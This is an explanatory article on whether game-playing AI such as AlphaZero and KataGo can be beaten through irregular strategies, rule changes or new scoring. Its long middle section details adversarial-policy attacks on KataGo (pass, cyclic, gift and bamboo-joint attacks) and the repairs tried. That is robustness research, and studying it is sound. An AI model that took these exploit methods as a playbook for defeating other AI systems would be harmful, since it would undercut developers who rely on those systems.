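# Whether a game-winning machine can be beaten by changing the rules or the way winners are ranked

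## What winning a game shows, and the argument that it shows little

Researchers have long used games such as chess, Go and poker to measure progress in artificial intelligence, because games have clear rules and an obvious test of success. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In January 2017, the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

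A common reply to these results is that the programs are brittle, meaning that they perform superbly in the contest their developers prepared them for but fail abruptly outside it. If so, someone who cannot beat a program under the usual rules might still beat it by playing in a way it has never encountered, changing the rules, or changing how the winner is chosen. These three methods, often grouped together as "changing the game", work by different mechanisms, and a program can be vulnerable to one but not another.

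### What a game consists of, and how a program learns one

A game's rules set its starting position, the legal moves and their fixed effects, and the goal. A contest also needs opponents and a way of naming a winner, which starts to matter once there are more than two players or more than one game. In a chess tournament, the rules of chess settle each game, but the organiser decides that a win earns one point and a draw half a point, and that the highest total takes the title. The organiser can change this scoring without changing the rules of chess.

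AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, starts from the rules and uses no human games. It learns by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. It combines a neural network with search. The network is a very large formula whose numerical settings, called weights, change during training. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move, as a first guess at which moves are worth trying, and a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. Search means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. It applies the rules to generate the positions that could follow, and uses the network to pick which lines to pursue and to judge the positions where it stops. Developers of Go programs measure the amount of search in "visits", the number of positions the program examines per move.

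The program starts training with random weights, so it plays randomly at first. It plays games against itself, searching before every move, and each result counts as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates of the result move towards the actual result. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to imitate. After tens of millions of games, the network is selective enough that the program needs comparatively little search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced the program, reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess program it defeated.

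Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing itself, and Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, did the same for backgammon in the 1990s. The great advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that any small thing a program discovers in self-play is immediately used against it. But the opponents are all versions of one program, so it never practises against a plan that none of them tries.

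The rules enter such a system in three places. Search requires them as code that computes what each move does. They also fix the shape of the network's inputs and outputs, since a Go board has 361 points and a chessboard 64 squares. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's developers design these input and output layers by hand, whereas programs in general game playing generate them automatically. In that research field, programs must play any game from a written description of its rules. Finally, the rules shape the weights, because every adjustment in training came from results under those rules. Replacing the code is easy, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

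### Three changes, and cheating

A challenger can keep the rules of the game and bring a new kind of opponent. The extreme case is an opponent with an irregular strategy, which is legal play unlike anything in the program's training, chosen because it causes the program to make mistakes. Amateurs have used such a strategy to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human.

A rule change alters the starting position, the legal moves, their effects or the goal. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* takes an example from the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get three in a row loses. The board and the moves stay the same, but what was good play in the ordinary game is now bad play. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish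 deep changes like this from superficial ones, such as a new look for a video game whose rules and objectives stay constant. They count altered starting conditions as superficial. That suits video games better than chess, where players have studied openings from one fixed arrangement for centuries.

The remaining change is to how the contest decides the winner, while the opponents and the rules of the game stay the same. This can mean changing the ranking criterion, which is the formula that ranks competitors by their results, or the qualification criterion, which determines which systems, aids or results count. For example, an organiser might give three points for a win instead of one, or admit only programs that run on a laptop. The machine may then lose its place even if it plays as well as before.

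All three differ from cheating, which breaks the rules in force. Someone who moves a rook diagonally or tampers with the opponent's computer has not changed the game of chess. An irregular strategy is legal by definition, a rule change binds both sides, and a new qualification criterion comes from whoever runs the event. Such a criterion can still change what counts as cheating, because it partly defines it. Consulting a chess program during play is cheating in an ordinary tournament but central to events where teams of humans and computers compete.

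### The brittleness argument

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The program's skill fits one set of rules, opponents and scoring.
2. A change in any of these destroys the fit.
3. The challenger can make or foresee the change, and adapts to it faster than the machine.
4. Therefore the challenger can beat the machine.

The most prominent recent statement of a similar argument is a 2026 position paper by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues on what game-playing programs reveal about general intelligence. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Most famous successes come from systems that developers tuned to a single game, and a slight change to the rules, visuals or environment can make their performance collapse. Programs that learn by trial and error overfit, becoming expert in the exact situations they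 trained on but failing to generalise. Shifting colours or positions on the screen can be enough to disable one. Togelius and his colleagues consider programs that plan ahead, as chess and Go programs do, more general, but these programs need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games do not offer.

Togelius and colleagues extend the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as predicting "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it has not seen. In an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that every language model failed on a game benchmark he had updated for them. When language models succeed at well-known games, the researchers attribute much of that success to the harness, the software that passes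 a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. They propose a severe test, in which a model must play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without earlier training on them, after only as much playing time as a human would need.

Others had made parts of the case before. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), a short paper, argues that victories in Go, chess, poker and Atari games did not bring general intelligence, and that researchers should turn to games in which rapid rule changes are normal. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. Ying and colleagues likewise attribute superhuman play mostly to optimisation over millions or billions of steps in fixed environments.

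Training produces the weights of a program like AlphaZero, so it is hard to deny that the program's skill fits the conditions of its training. The premise that a change destroys this fit is stronger than the wording in NYU's summary, which is that competence "can collapse". How much damage a change does presumably depends on the change. Reversing the goal of tic-tac-toe ruins every habit a player has, while a small change to one rarely used move in chess might ruin almost none.

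The argument depends most on the premise about speed, which the published comparison supports only modestly. Popular Science reports that a program driven by curiosity, one that seeks out situations it cannot yet predict, may need four million keyboard interactions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while an average human works out even new mechanics in under 10. That is a real gap in experience, but a challenger who hopes to win before the machine catches up has to learn in less actual time, and a computer can run many copies of a simple game at once, far faster than anyone plays. For a variant of chess or Go, where a few lines of code simulate the new rules perfectly, 37 hours of experience may take minutes. The human has the advantage where no such simulator exists, as Togelius and colleagues say of modern video games.

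Their conclusion also differs slightly from the one above, because they are asking how far game-playing programs are from general intelligence. They compare the programs with a human learning an unfamiliar game at leisure, and nobody in their argument chooses the change in order to win. A system could fail their test and still beat any particular person who challenged it.

Some evidence points the other way. Popular Science itself mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that combines a game-playing agent with a language model and can act in 3D games outside its training. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a general gaming agent that could adapt in real time when a studio adds content or players behave unpredictably. The company presented this as a possibility, so it shows where the work is heading more than what it has achieved. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose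 rules the player has to discover, gives a more direct measurement.

### Norbert Wiener on machines that learn

The argument has a loose precedent in the work of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote about game-playing machines when Samuel's checkers program was new. His definition of learning in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, already includes the idea of fit. He held that a system learns if it transforms incoming messages into outgoing ones and adjusts that transformation to improve its performance by some criterion of merit. In a game with fixed rules, the criterion is winning by those rules.

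Wiener then described two machines. The simpler one scores each legal move using a table of weights for factors such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and plays the highest-scoring move. Since the table never changes, an opponent who finds its weak point has found it "for all time". Wiener thus made the brittleness argument for irregular strategies some sixty years before the attacks on KataGo.

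Wiener's other machine periodically stops to review its past games and change the weights it gives to command, mobility and pieces, for example from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Old tricks may stop working against this machine. Samuel's program learned to beat Samuel fairly consistently after a day or so of play. Samuel, who was no checkers expert, then studied the game further and beat the program again. Wiener took the episode as proof that a machine can outgrow its maker's control. It also shows that neither side has a permanent lead in adapting.

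The nearest passage on changes to the rules themselves is in an earlier article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where Wiener (1960) considered machines that would learn to direct a nuclear war. He wrote that such a machine could not learn from real wars, partly because the techniques of war would have changed radically by the time it had gathered enough experience. This is a clear early version of the premise that a machine's fit to its task is lost when the task changes. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, and Wiener warned that if their rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, it might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

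The book also discusses the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts is umpire and keeps changing the rules. Wiener concluded that no successful policy can be learned under such an umpire, because winning has no meaning. The example seems to support the brittleness argument, but the same limit applies to the challenger. Someone who wants to beat a program by changing the rules therefore needs the new rules to last long enough for a win to count, and needs to win before the machine or its developers adapt. Wiener supplied most of the material for the brittleness argument but did not endorse its conclusion, and he expected roughly the opposite for machines that keep learning.

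### Which machine, and beaten at what

Wiener's two machines show that the word "machine" is ambiguous. It can mean a frozen system, which is a trained program that no longer learns and that nobody modifies when the contest changes. It can mean the system together with its developers, who may respond to the change with relearning (further training or training from scratch). Or it can mean a training method, which produces a new program for each new game.

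Whether AlphaZero is brittle depends on whether the name refers to the trained program or the method used to train it. Scientific American calls it "a brittle system" because it would be completely unable to cope with a game it has not learned. This is plainly true of the program once its weights are frozen, since a network with inputs for a chessboard cannot even take in a Go position. But developers used the same method to train separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from nothing each time. Calling the method brittle would require evidence that it fails when developers run it on the new rules. The distinction is less clear for general language models, which can read new rules and act on them during a game while their weights stay fixed.

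The game designer Frank Lantz took the distinction further in a 2024 essay. He argued that when someone follows a card printed with the best way to play blackjack, the person is playing blackjack and the card is not. He sees a Go program as a very elaborate card, which can lose to the same silly trick over and over because nothing in it registers that it is losing. KataGo's developers do notice the losses, mind them and patch the program, and for Lantz this is what playing a game looks like. A friend of his objected that one might as well deny that airplanes fly because they do not flap their wings. One can agree with the friend about the word "play" and still accept the practical point that when KataGo recovers from an attack, its developers have done much of the adapting.

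"Beaten" is also ambiguous. A machine may lose a game, lose on average over many games against one opponent, lose its rank in a field of competitors, or lose a title that depends on the organisers' criteria. It can lose in one of these senses without losing in the others. An opponent built to defeat the champion may lose to everyone else and finish last, and a champion that has not lost a game may lose its title if the points system changes.

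### Exploitability

Game theory measures the weakness that an irregular strategy attacks. The measure, called exploitability, is how much a strategy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner gains one point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores nothing.

A hypothetical program plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Its opponents, taken together, play scissors 60% of the time, rock 20% and paper 20%. The program wins 40% of games: 30% when its rock meets scissors (0.50 × 0.60), 5% when its paper meets rock (0.25 × 0.20) and 5% when its scissors meets paper (0.25 × 0.20). It loses 30% (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05), so it gains an average of 0.1 points a game and looks like a good player.

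Against an opponent who always plays paper, the program loses half the time by throwing rock, wins a quarter of the time by throwing scissors, and ties the rest, so it loses 0.25 points a game on average. An opponent who always played rock would break even against the program, and one who always played scissors would lose. No mix of the three throws can do better than the best single throw, so paper is the strongest reply and the program's exploitability is 0.25.

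In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is one with zero exploitability. (In games that favour one side, such as the player who moves first, theorists measure the loss from the result of best play by both sides.) Here the equilibrium strategy is to pick one of the three throws at random with equal probability, and no opponent can gain on average against it. The table compares it with the program and two simpler players.

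| Strategy | Average against the field | Average against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| The program (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors) | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Always paper | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Always rock | +0.40 | −1.00 |
| Equilibrium (one third each) | 0 | 0 |

The paper player wins its match against the program but does terribly against everyone else, and it finishes far below the program overall. Whether it has beaten the machine depends on whether that means winning the match or finishing higher in the field. If the organisers rank players by their worst match instead of their average, the equilibrium player overtakes the program, even though all the throws are the same.

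The equilibrium player is safe but wins nothing on average from a field that plays far too much scissors. Always playing rock would win an average of 0.40 a game against that field, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could exploit it by playing paper. Wiener had this trade-off in mind in 1960 when he doubted that the game theorist's best play is the best policy against a limited opponent. He wrote that Admiral Nelson could be so bold at sea because he correctly judged how inexperienced his enemies were, and that assuming perfect opponents would have committed him to a long and indecisive war.

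A strategy with zero exploitability can also become exploitable when the rules change. If a win with rock earned two points instead of one, and the loser lost two, the equilibrium would shift to 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. A player who still chose each move a third of the time would lose an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always played rock, because paper would win one point a third of the time and scissors would lose two points just as often.

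## Strange play that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu first published in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and professional players use it to analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings far above human strength, yet it loses to beginners. It won with legal moves under unchanged rules, which makes this the clearest case of an unusual strategy beating a champion.

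### The parts of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group that shares liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty is in "atari".

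A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Each side counts its remaining stones and the empty points that it alone surrounds, and White gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that counts every stone still on the board as alive, with a narrow exception, so a computer can score the game without any agreement between the players.

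### Training a program to beat one opponent

An adversary is a program trained only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. In this work, the victim was a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest well-tested network of 2022. The researchers allowed themselves to run this network on any position and read its outputs, but not to use its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program can do the same.

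The adversary is trained almost as AlphaZero is, except that it plays its training games against the victim and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. AlphaZero's search also assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero would, while the adversary's search takes the opponent's moves from the victim's own network. These predictions are accurate when the victim plays without search, but they underestimate a victim that looks ahead. Running the victim's full search at every such position would fix this, but it takes so much computation that the researchers mostly used the network alone.

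An untrained program loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which are public, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the final version without search, they gradually increased that version's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

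The strongest adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimated KataGo's computing more carefully and put the share at about 10%. The share matters because an adversary with more training than KataGo might win simply by playing better Go. This one had far less training, and its network needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position.

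### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took 20 GPU-days, originally estimated at 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

In a typical game, the adversary surrounds one corner and keeps it free of KataGo's stones. KataGo controls most of the remaining board, where the adversary leaves scattered stones that any human would call dead. Under automatic scoring these stones count as alive, so KataGo gets no points for the empty areas they touch. KataGo could capture them, but it passes. The adversary passes too, the game ends, and the adversary wins with its corner. In 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, although it was one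 move away from losing by 86.

Some Go players objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality, since it would have won under human scoring and had perhaps learned to pass as humans do when a game is clearly over. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play. The rules used here were the most common of the many sets KataGo trained on, and its network receives the current rules as an input. So KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing. The objection still has some force, because the attack works only under one scoring convention.

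The attack is also easy to stop. Doubling KataGo's search from 8 visits to 16 cut the adversary's win rate from 88% to 8%, even when the adversary's search modelled KataGo's replies exactly. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory the opponent could never take. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

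### The cyclic attack

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, the new adversary found a different method that also works against the unpatched version. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring.

A strong Go player on the team analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, played Black. White opens poorly, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. At move 74, White begins using the dead-looking stones in an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, Black's stones form a ring around them while White surrounds the ring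 from outside. At move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a move that someone who has played for a few months might find. Black plays elsewhere instead, and the ring can no longer escape.

In these games KataGo's network typically gives it a better than 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before. The adversary kept winning when KataGo searched much more:

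| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at a little over 128 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary is a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about novice level. The results are non-transitive, forming a loop: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and nearly everyone beats the adversary.

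The adversary also occasionally beat Go programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

### Kellin Pelrine's wins, and the word "superhuman"

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

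The game against KataGo at that setting followed the same plan as the adversary's. Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36, and by move 95 had made completing the ring KataGo's best move. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The human player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine even won after giving the KGS program nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against FineArt, Sai, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

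These wins started an argument about whether such programs should be called superhuman. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players beat the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues still use the term. Their estimate of KataGo's strength combines results between programs with a few matches against professionals. It assumes that results are transitive, meaning that a program that beats a strong player must be even stronger. The cyclic attack violates that assumption, so the estimate applies only to ordinary play.

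Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A system meets it if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately do much better. The best Go programs fail this test badly, because an amateur who took over early enough could defeat a cyclic attack almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

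In 2026 the leading Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one after starting with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using the cyclic attack or any similar trick. KataGo's lead in ordinary play therefore seems smaller than many people had assumed, though a top professional still wanted a head start. With the cyclic attack, Pelrine could give a version of the same program nine stones and still win.

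### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded in December 2022 by adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. He selected positions from the adversary's games, spent hours adding variations by hand, and started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the newer networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack. The repair had still made KataGo considerably harder to beat. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a 90% win rate would have taken about 10,000 GPU-days.

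Tseng and colleagues studied the effect of Wu's continued training and tested two other defences. The original adversary never beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year. After retuning, the adversary won 92% of games when KataGo searched relatively little, but its win rate fell to 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They also found a new weakness in this network, the gift attack. KataGo adds a stone where the adversary can capture two of its stones at once. Normally KataGo could then take one back, but Go forbids a recapture that would restore an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this one would. KataGo therefore loses two stones for nothing, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo trained with this rule, its network has an input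 that marks the forbidden moves, and the exchange would not have helped it even if the recapture had been legal. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024. Pelrine carried it out by hand against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the retuned cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for only 293 more GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

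The second defence was an arms race that started from the 2022 KataGo. The researchers trained the victim until it resisted the current adversary, then trained the adversary until it beat the new victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The final victim reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, as long as it used some search. But the adversary from the ninth round, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. FAR.AI, the non-profit where several of the researchers work, concluded in *Beyond the Board* that the victim's robustness did not carry over to unseen adversaries.

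As an independent check, the researchers trained another adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, using under 5% of the victim's training compute. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones separated by a gap. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the other point still connects the two sides. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring by move 102. The adversary then threatens to split a joint. The victim protects the joint, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring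 by capturing one of the stones in atari.

The third defence used a different network design. Strong Go programs had used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in small steps. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. In a vision transformer, distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

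The table shows how often each attack won at three amounts of search by the victim. A dash means Tseng and colleagues do not highlight a result for that setting.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
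| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | – | – | 78% |

### Why the programs misjudge rings

The ring shape seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by changing one or two stones, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test with the vision transformer on an 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black was winning, the network gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning, which fell to 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the ring.

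According to Wu, the network passes information about liberties around the ring but cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as much safer than it is. The experiments with broken rings fit this explanation. Nobody has traced the counting, though the researchers found a few components in a late layer of KataGo's network that respond strongly to whether a ring is complete, and Wu's extra training changed those components.

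Because the vision transformer also failed, convolution is unlikely to be the cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. The vulnerable programs were all trained by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits can learn a way of judging groups that works for nearly all the groups it encounters. Rings are rare in normal games, and when one appears, both players misjudge it in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake. The vision transformer became vulnerable early in its training, and further self-play made it stronger without removing the weakness.

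A lack of varied opponents is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If it were the whole problem, nine rounds of training against a changing adversary should have helped more than they did. The networks trained on many rings and still failed to learn a general rule about them. One reason may be that rings vary in size, in whether they contain an eye, in the state of the group inside, and in how many liberties each side has. Once an adversary finds one kind that works, its training does little to push it towards others, so the victim trains on only a narrow sample in each round.

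The gift and bamboo-joint attacks may have a partly separate cause. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that they delay the disaster just long enough for the network to miss it. That would explain why both attacks become less effective as the victim searches more, while the best cyclic attacks keep working.

### A frozen victim, and more search

The contest was arguably unfair because the victim could not learn. The adversary played about a million games against an opponent that never changed, whereas a human who lost a large ring the same way twice would start to watch for it. Wang and colleagues chose this setting because people usually run trained programs with fixed weights, and Pelrine's wins show that a challenger does not need a million games once someone has found the attack. KataGo and its developers together could adapt, however. Each time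 Wu added examples of an attack, that version of it almost stopped working.

In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. A developer can thus defend against a known attack with relatively little computing, but an attacker willing to use more can keep finding variants. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updates itself during an attack might resist better, but they did not test one.

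Letting KataGo search for longer is a good defence against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks but a poor one against the best cyclic attacks. With unlimited search, it would never make a mistake. To test realistic amounts, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. However, these games came from an earlier adversary. The fully trained one, which had practised against victims with more search, set traps that took longer to play out. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it failed in all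 five.

### KataGo since 2024, and other AI systems

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That same month KataGo began releasing larger networks, which their software could not run without further work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well the current program would resist a newly trained adversary. Wu's additions have presumably made the known attacks much less effective. In 2026 KataGo gained support for transformer networks, which, according to its release notes, are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Given the earlier experiment, this change alone probably does not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's hybrid of transformer and convolutional designs, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional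 network but remained vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues conclude that making an AI system more capable does not always make it robust enough, and that similar failures in financial trading or self-driving cars could be serious. They add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and call for tests in other settings. In the follow-up, Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, because the programs are far better than humans on average, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and self-play already trains a program against an opponent that is trying to beat it. If robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, they expect it to be harder still in open-ended uses.

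How far this carries over to other systems depends on the cause of the failure. If the fault lies in self-play against a single opponent, it says less about systems trained in other ways, and Tseng and colleagues point to methods from poker and Stratego that may be more robust. Attackers may also lack a copy of the victim to practise against for as long as they like, as the Go researchers had. Since defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, Tseng and colleagues think it might be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it on a large enough collection of attacks, if someone can find a faster way to produce them.

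## When irregular strategies work and when they cannot

Chess players were looking for ways to confuse computers decades before anyone trained a program to beat KataGo. Their methods worked for years, then stopped working. Video game players have found similar weaknesses, one of which lasted only a few days. In one form of poker, researchers have shown that a program has almost no weakness left to find. Comparing these cases helps identify what an irregular strategy needs to work.

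### Anti-computer chess

The leading chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on search and on largely handwritten rules for judging positions. A typical program looked as many moves ahead as time allowed. It scored the positions where it stopped using a formula based on factors such as each side's pieces, king safety and pawn structure. It then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent made the best replies. Anything beyond the last positions it examined could affect the choice only if the formula happened to reflect it. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this problem the horizon effect in 1973.

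Players using anti-computer strategies try to put the important events beyond that horizon. Suppose a program searches ten half-moves ahead, five by each side. It will find a trap that works after six half-moves, so the trap is useless. A slow plan that takes 20 half-moves to work has a chance, because the search may show no difference between moves that stop the plan and moves that ignore it.

Closed positions suit slow plans because the pawns block one another, leaving the pieces few ways through, and a player may spend many moves preparing a breakthrough. In an open position, captures and threats come quickly, and a fast program rarely misses one. The grandmaster Karsten Müller expected Kramnik to seek closed positions in his 2002 match against a computer, writing that they are very difficult for a computer to understand (Mueller, 2002).

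Players also tried to get programs out of their opening books, the stored opening moves that programs can play without calculating. This worked less well, because an odd early move often hurt the player more than it hurt the program.

For a while, slow and careful play was enough to beat chess programs. In 1984 David Levy, a Scottish master who specialised in it, beat the computer world champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0. In 1989 Levy lost by the same score to a newer program, Deep Thought. The same change happened more slowly at the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where equal numbers of people and programs played each other. People won by 84 points to 60 in 1992, but the programs won by 151½ to 148½ in 1997.

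### Kasparov and Kramnik

Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. In the rematch he tried anti-computer openings, once moving his queen's pawn a single square to take Deep Blue away from its stored opening moves. He later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess".

The conditions made it hard for Kasparov to find a real weakness. He could not see Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his. The rules also let the team modify the program between games, and IBM said it did so to fix weaknesses the match had revealed. Kasparov therefore had to guess where the program was weak and give up some of his own strengths to test the guess, knowing that any weakness he found might be fixed by the next game.

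Vladimir Kramnik had much better terms when he played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Fritz's maker, ChessBase, had to freeze the code several months before the match and give Kramnik that version to practise against. During the match, the team could change only the program's opening preferences. If a game went beyond 56 moves, Kramnik could stop for the night and analyse the position with his copy of Fritz.

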